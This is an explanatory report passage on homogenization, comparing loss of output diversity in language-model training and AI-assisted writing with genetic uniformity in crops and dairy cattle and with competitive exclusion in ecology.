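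MARA and UCPO use the probability of each text instead of counting, so they can reward an unusual wording as much as a new idea. UCPO's theoretical analysis of collapse groups solutions by reasoning strategy, but its training weights depend on individual texts. UCPO raised one measure of variety among correct solutions, the share of mathematical expressions that don't appear in the other solutions, from 0.182 to 0.215. However, rewriting an equation could raise that measure without changing the approach.

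Giving every answer an equal share of the probability can reduce the variety that matters. Suppose one proof can be worded in ten ways and another in only one. If each wording gets an equal share, the first proof gets 91% of the probability, compared with 50% if each proof gets an equal share.

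## Sameness in open-ended writing and across models

A request for a story or a holiday idea has many good answers, so developers usually train on human judgement rather than checking for a correct answer, as they can in maths. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning maximizes the predicted score, usually with a KL penalty.

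### An early comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries better, but they were much less varied in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference.

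They also tried a stronger KL penalty, but both quality and variety fell, even though the penalty should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Again, training didn't produce the result that the formula for the best policy would suggest.

Kirk and colleagues' evidence was limited to summaries. In initial tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

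### Counting useful alternatives

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) later measured variety in answers to 1,100 prompts like those people give chatbots, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?" Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on human labels applies this test, and its labels matched people's 79% of the time.

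The benchmark also has a utility score that combines variety and quality. Repeated answers score zero, and later answers count for less because the user may have stopped asking. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10. The table shows results for some of the 20 models, with ten answers per prompt.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
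| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Smaller models usually gave more distinct answers, but not always more useful ones. The smallest Llama model had the most variety and a lower utility score than the largest.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most leading models. They named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. The researchers expect a broader group of people to be more varied still. But these eight knew what the test was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers. Comparing a model with a group is also fair only if the model is serving a group, because one person asked five times would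 probably name the same car each time too.

### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* compares 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers from each model to each request. The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request (the cosine of their embeddings) exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

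These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. The paper's baseline is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with about 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question.

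*Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between model families on stories based on proverbs. The same caution applies here, because the proverb already determines much of each story's meaning.

Changes in similarity over time are easier to interpret because the topic affects old and new models alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that answers from different models have become more similar in meaning across model generations.

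### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training with DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

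| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss came before preference training. The Think model's SFT data came from only two other models, while the Instruct model's came from several, which may explain why Think lost more diversity during SFT. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and recovered some of the lost diversity. Preference training still had a substantial effect on Instruct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites another study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, so which stage reduces diversity more probably depends on the data.

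On creative writing, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories were better than the base model's only about half the time. This result doesn't rule out reward optimization as a cause of lost variety, because a program checked many of RL-Zero's answers and nothing rewarded good fiction. The Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, while their effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Some of the variety they lost was probably bad writing.

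### Favourites learned before fine-tuning

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics. When they asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model clearly favoured one for each topic, even though none of these metaphors appeared in the training examples.

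They next added one metaphor per topic to the training data. The added metaphor then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers if it was already the model's favourite, but in only 1% to 12% if it was the model's sixth most common. Adding a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results contradict the second claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after seeing five to seven copies of it. Commercial fine-tuning data is also far larger than theirs and could contain many copies of the same idea.

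Base models without any fine-tuning showed similar favourites. Given only the start of a sentence, the models produced varied metaphors. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." made the answers much more uniform, and Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. This is good evidence that the preference existed before fine-tuning, but it could still have come from chatbots, because recent base models may have learned from web pages that contain chatbot answers.

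### A taste for familiar text

Even with a perfect optimizer, human preferences could favour predictable answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They assume that the reward for an answer y is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is its real quality, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias. With a KL penalty of strength b, the best policy is then proportional to

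π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/b), with γ = 1 + α/b

The bias therefore raises the share of the more common answers among equally good ones. Suppose three equally good answers start with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α is four times b, then γ is 5 and the shares become 97%, 3% and 0.01%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.46 to 1.15.

To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure predictability. This supports the hypothesis, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. If clearer answers are both more predictable and more helpful, some of the estimated bias is raters correctly preferring better answers.

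Reward models could add a bias of their own. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that reward model scores matched average human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model wrongly prefers one of two equally good answers, strong optimization will push the language model toward that answer. But correlations usually fall when we compare only items with similar ratings, so we can't tell from this result how large the problem is.

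### Decoding settings and prompts

Sameness could also come from how a program samples answers. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that sameness persists at high temperatures, and that the markers chatbots use to separate speakers also make answers less varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 when answers were sampled with a method called min-p at a temperature of 2. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a weak test because human evaluations don't show that min-p increases diversity.

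They tried different wordings instead. Requests such as "avoid clichés" made the embeddings more varied and the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance.

Showing the model its earlier answers works better. When the *NoveltyBench* team kept previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the human group's variety. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for five answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The probabilities may not matter much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o scored 89.8% for coverage when asked for up to 50 answers, and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities.

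Many of the answers that seem to be missing are therefore only rare. But most people ask once, so they may all get the same answer.

### Why separate models agree

Optimization makes independently trained models more alike only if something else has already given them the same favourite answers. Otherwise, they could settle on different ones. If two models both start with the 60%, 30% and 10% shares above, their answers match 46% of the time before training and 94% after it. But if one model chooses a river 55% of the time and a thief 45%, and the other does the reverse, the same sharpening lowers their rate of agreement from 49.5% to 39%.

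The base models Fortier and colleagues tested show both cases. With the helpful opening, Llama usually compared time to a river, while OLMo and Qwen usually compared it to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

Models probably favour the same answers partly because they share training data. Developers use many of the same human texts, and they also train on the output of each other's models. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, for example, learned partly from answers by OpenAI's GPT models. This would explain why models from different companies are similar, but nobody has yet measured how much of the similarity comes from each source. Later training can add to the similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares two model families stage by stage and finds that their answers continued to converge in meaning during preference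 training, even as some differences in style grew.

### When everyone adopts the better tool

Similarity between models matters less if everyone uses the same one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study firms that choose between their own judgement and a shared hiring algorithm. They show that a more accurate algorithm can make all the firms worse off.

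Two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's own reviewers recognize this applicant 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's reviewers. An algorithm recognizes the applicant 70% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and if the outstanding applicant isn't recognized in a firm's ranking, they rank too low for that firm to hire.

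| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's chance of the best applicant | Firm B's chance | Chance that either firm hires them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only A | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, each does worse than if neither had. The second firm can no longer catch the first firm's mistake, because it makes the same one. Unlike in a crop monoculture, the loss here doesn't require a disease or other shock.

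The loss isn't inevitable. If the algorithm were right 80% of the time, both firms would do better with it than with their own reviewers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

### Better stories that are more alike

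In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers received plot ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other (*Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, 2026). *AI and jobs* (2025) calls this a social dilemma because each writer gains while the group loses novelty.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes a similar result from a brainstorming study. People who used language models each produced ideas as varied as those of people who didn't, but their ideas were much less varied as a group. Each person could therefore see a good range in their own ideas and have no reason to notice the overlap with everyone else's.

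The narrowing seems to depend on how people use the tool. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment using 300 plots from ten AI personas. It argues that the original trade-off may come from giving everyone the same kind of AI help rather than from AI help itself.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found the opposite trend in an experiment with repeated rounds of story writing. AI-only networks started with the most varied stories but lost variety over time. Mixed networks of people and AI started at about the same level as people alone, then gained variety and finished with the most. Neither change would have shown up in a single round. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most experiments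 have tested only a few fixed combinations of AI models, tasks and users, so we can't yet predict which of these patterns ordinary use will follow.

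## Crop and livestock monocultures

Farmers who all plant the highest-yielding variety face much the same trade-off as writers who share an AI model. Their choice of varieties may also be narrow already, because breeders decide which plants become parents.

The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) has figures for the United States in 1969 that help to separate breeding from adoption.

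| Crop | Varieties available | Major varieties | Share of land planted with the major varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peas | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Potatoes | 82 | 4 | 72% |
| Cotton | 50 | 3 | 53% |
| Wheat | 269 | 9 | 50% |

Pea growers could choose from 50 varieties but planted two of them on almost all their land, so their choices removed most of the diversity that breeders had supplied.

Breeding can reduce a crop's genetic diversity even if farmers plant many different varieties. Breeders prefer to cross parents that already perform well, because an unfamiliar plant brings many unfavourable genes along with any useful one. This improves the crop steadily, but many of the new varieties then share ancestors.

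The two kinds of loss also differ in how easily people can undo them. Farmers can return to a neglected variety as soon as there is enough seed. Breeders who have lost a gene from their stocks have to find it in an old variety, a wild relative or a gene bank, then spend years crossing it into a modern crop.

### The 1970 corn blight

To make hybrid maize seed, a company crosses two inbred lines. Each plant has male flowers in the tassel and female flowers on the ears, so the company must stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the tassels by hand. In the 1960s, companies cut this labor cost by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which make no viable pollen.

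The cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains the mitochondria, which have a few genes of their own, including the one that causes this sterility. Maize inherits its mitochondria from the seed-bearing parent, so the hybrid seed carried the gene too. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of US maize had Texas cytoplasm in 1970.

The gene also made plants vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. Race T, a new form of the blight fungus, makes a toxin that harms maize with Texas cytoplasm but not normal maize. In *ChLae1 and ChVel1 Regulate T-toxin Production, Virulence, Oxidative Stress Response, and Development* (2012), Wu, Oide and colleagues attribute race T's aggressiveness entirely to this toxin. In their laboratory test, the toxin killed bacteria that carried the maize gene.

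Maize was more varied in other ways. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes the plant pathologist Art Hooker, who pointed out in the spring of 1970 that companies used many inbred lines, which made the hybrids genetically variable. But that variability was little help because most of the hybrids shared the gene that made them susceptible to the blight.

Race T spread through the southeastern states between February and June 1970 and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. In July, forecasters expected a national yield of 83.1 bushels per acre, but by December the estimate had fallen to 71.7. Bauer puts the loss at about 15%, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* at about 16%. Drought in the western Corn Belt caused part of the shortfall, so the loss from blight alone was probably smaller. AgWeb's figure of 25% may include crops that were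 damaged but not lost.

Final figures from the US Department of Agriculture show that national yield fell by 16% between 1969 and 1970, the year of the epidemic. It fell by a larger percentage in seven later years, including 1988, 1993 and 2012. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post that defends the usual account of the epidemic, attributes the falls in 1988 and 1993 to drought and floods. It argues that 1970 still stands out because the weather was fine, but the claim of fine weather conflicts with Bauer's account of the drought. Many fields lost nearly everything in the epidemic, which national averages don't show.

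Yields recovered to 88.1 bushels in 1971 and reached 97.0 in 1972. Normal cytoplasm had become uncommon in farmers' fields but was still available, because breeders maintain a male-sterile line with pollen from a fertile version of it. Seed companies stopped using Texas cytoplasm in 1971 and went back to removing tassels, according to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017).

There wasn't enough resistant seed for every farmer in 1971, and about 55% of the Corn Belt's maize area had slight or mild infections that August. Bauer considers the cool, dry summer the main reason the infections didn't become severe.

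*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error. Companies didn't know about the weakness when they adopted the cytoplasm, but warnings followed. Bruns traces race T to the Philippines in 1961. University of Wisconsin Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a field test from before the epidemic in which, among otherwise identical lines, only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to a different blight. The larger mistake was probably relying so heavily on one cytoplasm after these warnings.

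An epidemic on this scale required both uniformity and warm, damp weather. General genetic diversity does not guarantee safety either. The National Research Council cites the American chestnut, a varied species that a fungus almost wiped out because the trees shared a weakness.

### From one banana to another

Until the middle of the twentieth century, banana exporters sold mostly one variety, Gros Michel. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus that blocks a plant's water supply, spread through plantations in Latin America. By the 1960s, exporters had largely switched to another single variety, Cavendish, which resisted the strain responsible. Both varieties are seedless, so growers multiply them from shoots or tissue cultures, and plants within each variety are nearly identical genetically.

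A newer strain, tropical race 4 (TR4), also kills Cavendish. It spread from South-East Asia and reached Colombia in 2019. Ecuador, the largest banana exporter, had its first case in September 2025, according to Diario Correo. The government confirmed a second in July 2026 and began a national contingency plan (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). By late September, officials were monitoring two outbreaks in the southern province of El Oro (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). A specialist interviewed by Zumba (2026, *Freddy Magdama*) criticized the containment work and warned that the El Niño weather pattern could speed the strain's spread.

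TR4 spreads more slowly than corn blight because its spores travel mainly in soil, water and planting material rather than on the wind. But recovery is much harder, because the fungus can survive in soil for decades and exporters have no equally convenient variety to switch to. In 2024 Australia approved a genetically modified Cavendish that resists TR4. Its resistance gene came from a wild banana, so this remedy depended on genetic diversity outside the plantations.

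### Effective population size in dairy cattle

Dairy breeders can lose variety even in a huge population. A bull can have many thousands of calves by artificial insemination, so a few bulls may father most of the next generation. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealized population, in which every animal has the same chance of becoming a parent, that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. With N_m breeding males and N_f breeding females, the usual approximation is

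N_e = 4 N_m N_f / (N_m + N_f)

A million cows and 25 equally used bulls therefore have an effective size of about 100. *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size* gives a similar figure, around 100, for Holsteins, the dominant dairy breed, although there are millions of them.

An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the chance that its two copies of a gene come from the same copy in an ancestor. In a closed population with effective size N_e, average inbreeding rises each generation by about 1/(2N_e) of the remaining distance to 100%, or 0.5% of that distance when N_e is 100.

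Genomic selection has made this process faster. Breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters produced milk before they could judge him well. They can now estimate his merit from his DNA when he is a calf. In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) studied bulls born between 2005 and 2015 from three French dairy breeds. The time between generations fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2, and genetic gain per year rose by 33% to 71%.

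The table compares inbreeding in Holsteins after genomic selection began. All three estimates use long stretches of DNA in which an animal's two copies are identical. The North American rates are approximate because they come from rounded averages (0.12 in 2011 and 0.15 in 2016) and a three-year generation.

| Holstein population | Increase per year | Increase per generation | Effective size implied by the rate |
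|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.55% | 1.36% | 37 |
| North American | about 0.7% | about 2% | about 25 |
| Dutch-Flemish | – | 2.1% | 24 |

The North American averages come from *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*, and the Dutch-Flemish rate comes from *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks*. All three implied sizes are below 50, a common minimum in conservation guidelines for livestock.

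Inbreeding tends to reduce milk production and fertility. Selection has so far raised milk production much faster than inbreeding lowers it, so a breed can lose diversity while improving in the main trait it is bred for.

A faster breeding programme doesn't always speed up inbreeding. In the other two French breeds, Montbéliarde and Normande, Doublet and colleagues found no significant change in the yearly rate of inbreeding. Since generations became much shorter in both breeds, inbreeding per generation must have slowed, unless the yearly rate rose by too little to detect.

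Breeders can also limit inbreeding directly through optimal contribution selection. They choose how many offspring each animal should have, rather than using only the best animals, to maximize average merit without exceeding a set level of relatedness. For unrelated bulls, this means limiting Σc_i², the sum of their squared shares of the offspring.

Suppose three unrelated bulls have merits of 10, 9 and 8. Using only the best bull gives an average merit of 10 and an effective number of bulls (1/Σc_i², where c_i is each bull's share of the calves) of 1. Using all three equally lowers the average merit to 9 and raises the effective number to 3. If they father 8, 5 and 2 of every 15 calves, the average merit is 9.4 and the effective number is 2.42. No other division gives a higher average merit with an effective number at least that high, so a breeder who requires that much variety does best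 with this mixture.

In the Dutch-Flemish programme, inbreeding fell for a time around 2000, when breeders introduced this method. They also changed their breeding goals at about the same time, so we can't tell how much the method contributed. Inbreeding rose sharply again after genomic selection began. Frozen semen from older bulls can also bring back lost variants, if someone stored it before those variants disappeared.

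### How long can selection continue?

If selection uses up variation, improvement should eventually stop. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson calculated a limit for a trait that depends on many genes with small effects. If only genetic drift reduces the variation, each generation's gain is smaller than the last by a fraction 1/(2N_e), where N_e is the effective population size. A first-generation gain of R therefore leads to a total gain of 2N_e R, half of it in the first 1.4N_e generations.

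With an effective population size of 100, the total gain from selection is 200 times the gain in the first generation, and reaching half of it takes about 140 generations. With an effective size of 25, the total is only 50 times the first generation's gain, and reaching half takes about 35 generations, or about a century for cattle with a three-year generation. A breeder who selects very few parents may therefore lose much of the possible long-term gain without noticing a slowdown for decades.

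The longest test of such limits began at the University of Illinois in 1896. Researchers started with one maize population and selected separate lines for high and low oil and for high and low protein. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after about 100 generations.

| Content of the kernel | Starting population | High line | Low line |
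|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |

The high lines were still responding to selection after a century, without any new plants from outside. The low lines stopped responding, apparently because they had reached biological limits rather than run out of genetic variation. Oil can't fall below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that seeds with any less protein might not survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that when researchers reversed selection in the low lines after 48 generations, oil and protein quickly began to rise.

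The response lasted so long partly because many genes affect oil content. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between high and low lines that revealed at least 50 relevant regions of DNA. None accounted for more than 2% of the difference, so selection changes each one slowly. New mutations probably helped too. They also seem to explain why, in a flour beetle experiment cited in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, pupae kept getting heavier through 130 generations of selection with only a small decline in genetic variation.

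These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that selection for one trait soon exhausts all useful variation. But they show only that enough variation remained for the selected trait to keep changing. A maize population could respond to selection for oil for a century and still have no resistance to a new disease.

### Did crop diversity fall over the twentieth century?

There is no baseline for calculating what percentage of the world's crop diversity was lost during the twentieth century, because nobody surveyed the world's crop varieties or their genes in 1900. In the 1990s, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization popularized the claim that 75% was lost, a figure that is widely repeated but doesn't come from a worldwide measurement.

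Counts from particular places can show little net loss of varieties. In *Crop Diversity Report Card for the Twentieth Century* (2009), Paul Heald and Susannah Chapman compared US seed catalogues for 48 crops and counted 7,262 varieties for 1903 and 7,100 for 2004. Most of the old varieties were no longer in the catalogues, but others had replaced them. These counts don't measure how genetically different the varieties were or how many people grew them.

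Genetic studies are better evidence about breeding. In *Genetic diversity trends in twentieth century crop cultivars*, van de Wouw, van Hintum and colleagues (2010) combined 44 studies of eight field crops and found no substantial long-term decline in diversity among newly released varieties. Diversity was 6% lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, but it seems to have risen again later.

This result suggests that professional breeders did not steadily reduce crop diversity. It doesn't measure how diversity changed when farmers replaced landraces, the varied local populations they had maintained themselves, with modern varieties. It also gives a variety grown on a million farms the same weight as one grown on ten. The National Research Council describes an earlier version of this dispute, in which one researcher argued that US crops had become more diverse after 1969 and another replied that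 more varieties may not mean more genetic diversity if they share ancestors.

*Increasing homogeneity in global food supplies and the implications for food security* (Khoury, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2014) examines the diversity of crop species in the food supplies of 152 countries from 1961 to 2009. The average country came to rely on more crops, in more even proportions. But national food supplies also became more alike, as wheat, soybeans and other major crops spread while some local staples declined.

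### Growing varieties and crops together

Farmers can sometimes restore useful diversity quickly. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2000) describes a test of this on thousands of hectares of rice in Yunnan, China. Local glutinous rice sold for a high price but was very susceptible to blast, a fungal disease. Farmers planted single rows of it between groups of rows of a more resistant hybrid, and the researchers compared these fields with plots of each variety alone.

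Blast was 94% less severe on glutinous rice grown in the mixtures than on glutinous rice grown alone, and the mixed rice yielded 89% more grain per plant. Rows of resistant rice separated the susceptible plants, and this distance made it harder for the fungus to spread. Farmers would have needed about 1.18 hectares of separate plots to match the harvest from one hectare of the mixture. By the end of the two-year programme, they had stopped spraying fungicide against blast.

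Two varieties were enough because they differed in resistance to the main disease. A mixture of equally susceptible varieties might have done little, however different they were in other ways. The National Research Council likewise expects blends to slow an epidemic only if some of the varieties have effective resistance. (Ecologists have run similar experiments with mixtures of wild plants.)

Variety between crops can also make a country's total harvest steadier. *National food production stabilized by crop diversity* (Renard and Tilman, 2019) covers five decades of yields for 176 crops in 91 countries and measures diversity by the effective number of crops, exp(H), where H is the Shannon index. Countries with more diversity had steadier harvests and fewer years with sharp losses, even after adjusting for irrigation, fertilizer and weather. The stabilizing effect of diversity was about as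 large as the destabilizing effect of variable rainfall.

Averaging could produce this effect. Suppose a country grows ten equally important crops, and the yield of each typically varies by 20% from year to year. If the yields vary independently, the total varies by only about 6%. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the total varies by about 15%. The benefit therefore depends on whether the crops fail in different years. The study compared countries without assigning crops to them at random, so other differences between the countries could explain part of the result.

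### What uniformity buys

Uniform crops are easier for machines to harvest and for processors to handle. Better varieties also raise yields. US maize yields averaged about 26 bushels per acre from 1866 to 1936, with almost no improvement (Nielsen 2023, *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.*). After hybrids spread, yields rose by about 0.8 bushels per acre a year, and from the mid-1950s by about 1.9. They reached 186.5 bushels per acre in 2025. The National Research Council attributes roughly half of the yield gains in major US crops over several decades to better varieties, and much of the rest to changes such as more fertilizer and better weed control.

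These gains are much larger than the loss from the 1970 epidemic, since a 16% loss in one year averages about 0.3% a year over fifty years. But the gains didn't require so many hybrids to share one cytoplasm. Yields kept rising at about the same rate after companies stopped using that cytoplasm, so its main benefit had been cheaper seed.

Growing several varieties can reduce the harvest if one is clearly best. The farmer with yields of 8, 7, 7 and 6 tonnes per hectare gets 8 from the best variety alone and 7 from an equal mixture. Suppose each variety has an independent 10% chance of failing completely in any year. The expected harvest is then 7.2 tonnes with one variety and 6.3 with four, but the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand. The mixture has the higher expected harvest only if growing the best variety alone raises its chance of failure above about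 21%.

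## Competition and coexistence in ecosystems and microbes

Natural selection has no goal, but competition for one scarce resource is the closest thing in nature to a single objective. If the same resource limits every species, each survives or dies out according to how well it copes with the shortage.

### Two species and one nutrient

Suppose two species of algae share a well-mixed tank and need the same nutrient. A common formula for a species' growth rate is rR/(K + R), where R is the concentration of the nutrient, r is the species' maximum growth rate, and K is the concentration at which it grows at half that rate. Each species also loses a fraction m of its cells per day. Growth and losses balance when the concentration is

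R* = mK/(r − m)

| Species | r (per day) | K | m (per day) | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Species A grows faster than B while the nutrient concentration is above 3.5, so it may take an early lead. But the algae use up the nutrient as they multiply. Once the concentration falls below 1.0, A declines while B keeps growing, until B has brought the concentration down to 0.5. At that level, A gains about 11% a day and loses 20%, so its numbers halve roughly every eight days.

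In what ecologists call competitive exclusion, the species with the lowest R* displaces the others because it can survive on the least nutrient, even if another species grows faster when the nutrient is plentiful.

The two species can't coexist at equilibrium because the concentration would have to be 0.5 and 1.0 at the same time. More generally, n species impose n conditions, but k limiting factors provide only k quantities that can adjust to meet them. The number of species therefore can't exceed the number of limiting factors, except by coincidence. A limiting factor is anything that restrains growth and that the species affect, such as a nutrient or light. Leibold and colleagues (2017) point out that each species of herbivore could also act as a limiting factor.

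This rule sets only a maximum. Two nutrients can support two species only if each species is limited by a different nutrient, and one species may be better at getting both. The rule also assumes even mixing and constant conditions. If the nutrient in the tank often surged above 3.5, A might survive on the surges. Lakes can contain dozens of species of algae but only a few scarce nutrients, a mismatch that the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called the "paradox of the plankton" in 1961.

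### When does evolution maximize anything?

The same reasoning applies to variants within a species. *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) considers a rare mutant entering a stable population. In the paper's simplest models, the existing type affects the mutant only through its numbers. Selection then always favours the type that can reach the larger population, and the two types can't coexist. If the strength of competition also depends on how the two types differ, coexistence becomes possible, but selection no longer has to increase population size or growth rate.

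Niche overlap, ρ, compares competition between two types with competition within each type. The types can coexist if the ratio of their competitive abilities lies between ρ and 1/ρ. If each type competes half as strongly with the other as with itself, ρ is 0.5, and both survive as long as neither has more than twice the other's competitive ability. With complete overlap, ρ is 1, and even a tiny advantage lets one type exclude the other. Rohr and Loeuille conclude that evolution doesn't maximize these population properties for most traits.

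### Fertilizing a meadow

If a shortage of several nutrients helps plants to coexist, supplying those nutrients should remove species. Harpole and Tilman tested this in *Grassland Species Loss Resulting from Reduced Niche Dimension* (2007) by adding different combinations of water, nitrogen, phosphorus, and a mix of potassium and similar nutrients to a Californian grassland. The more of these they added, the more species disappeared. According to Scitizen's *Too Much of Too Many Good Things* (2007), the loss was greatest with all four, when one exotic grass took over and shaded the ground.

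Harpole, Sullivan and colleagues (2016), in *Addition of multiple limiting resources reduces grassland diversity*, repeated the test at 45 sites on five continents. They added nitrogen, phosphorus, and a mix of potassium and other nutrients, in all seven combinations, for three to eight years. The effective number of species (1/Σp²) fell further with each additional nutrient, including at the 11 sites where extra nutrients did not produce the expected increase in plant growth.

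But nitrogen alone could produce much the same pattern. Suppose nitrogen removes 20% of species and the other nutrients remove none. Nitrogen is in one of the three single-nutrient treatments, two of the three pairs, and the full mixture. Average losses would then rise with the number of nutrients added, from about 7% to 13% to 20%, even though only nitrogen had an effect.

Harpole and colleagues argue that no single nutrient was responsible, because a combination of nutrients caused the greatest loss at 31 of the 45 sites. This is weak evidence. If only nitrogen mattered, and chance decided which of the four treatments containing nitrogen caused the greatest loss, we would expect it to be a combination at about 34 sites, because three of the four are combinations.

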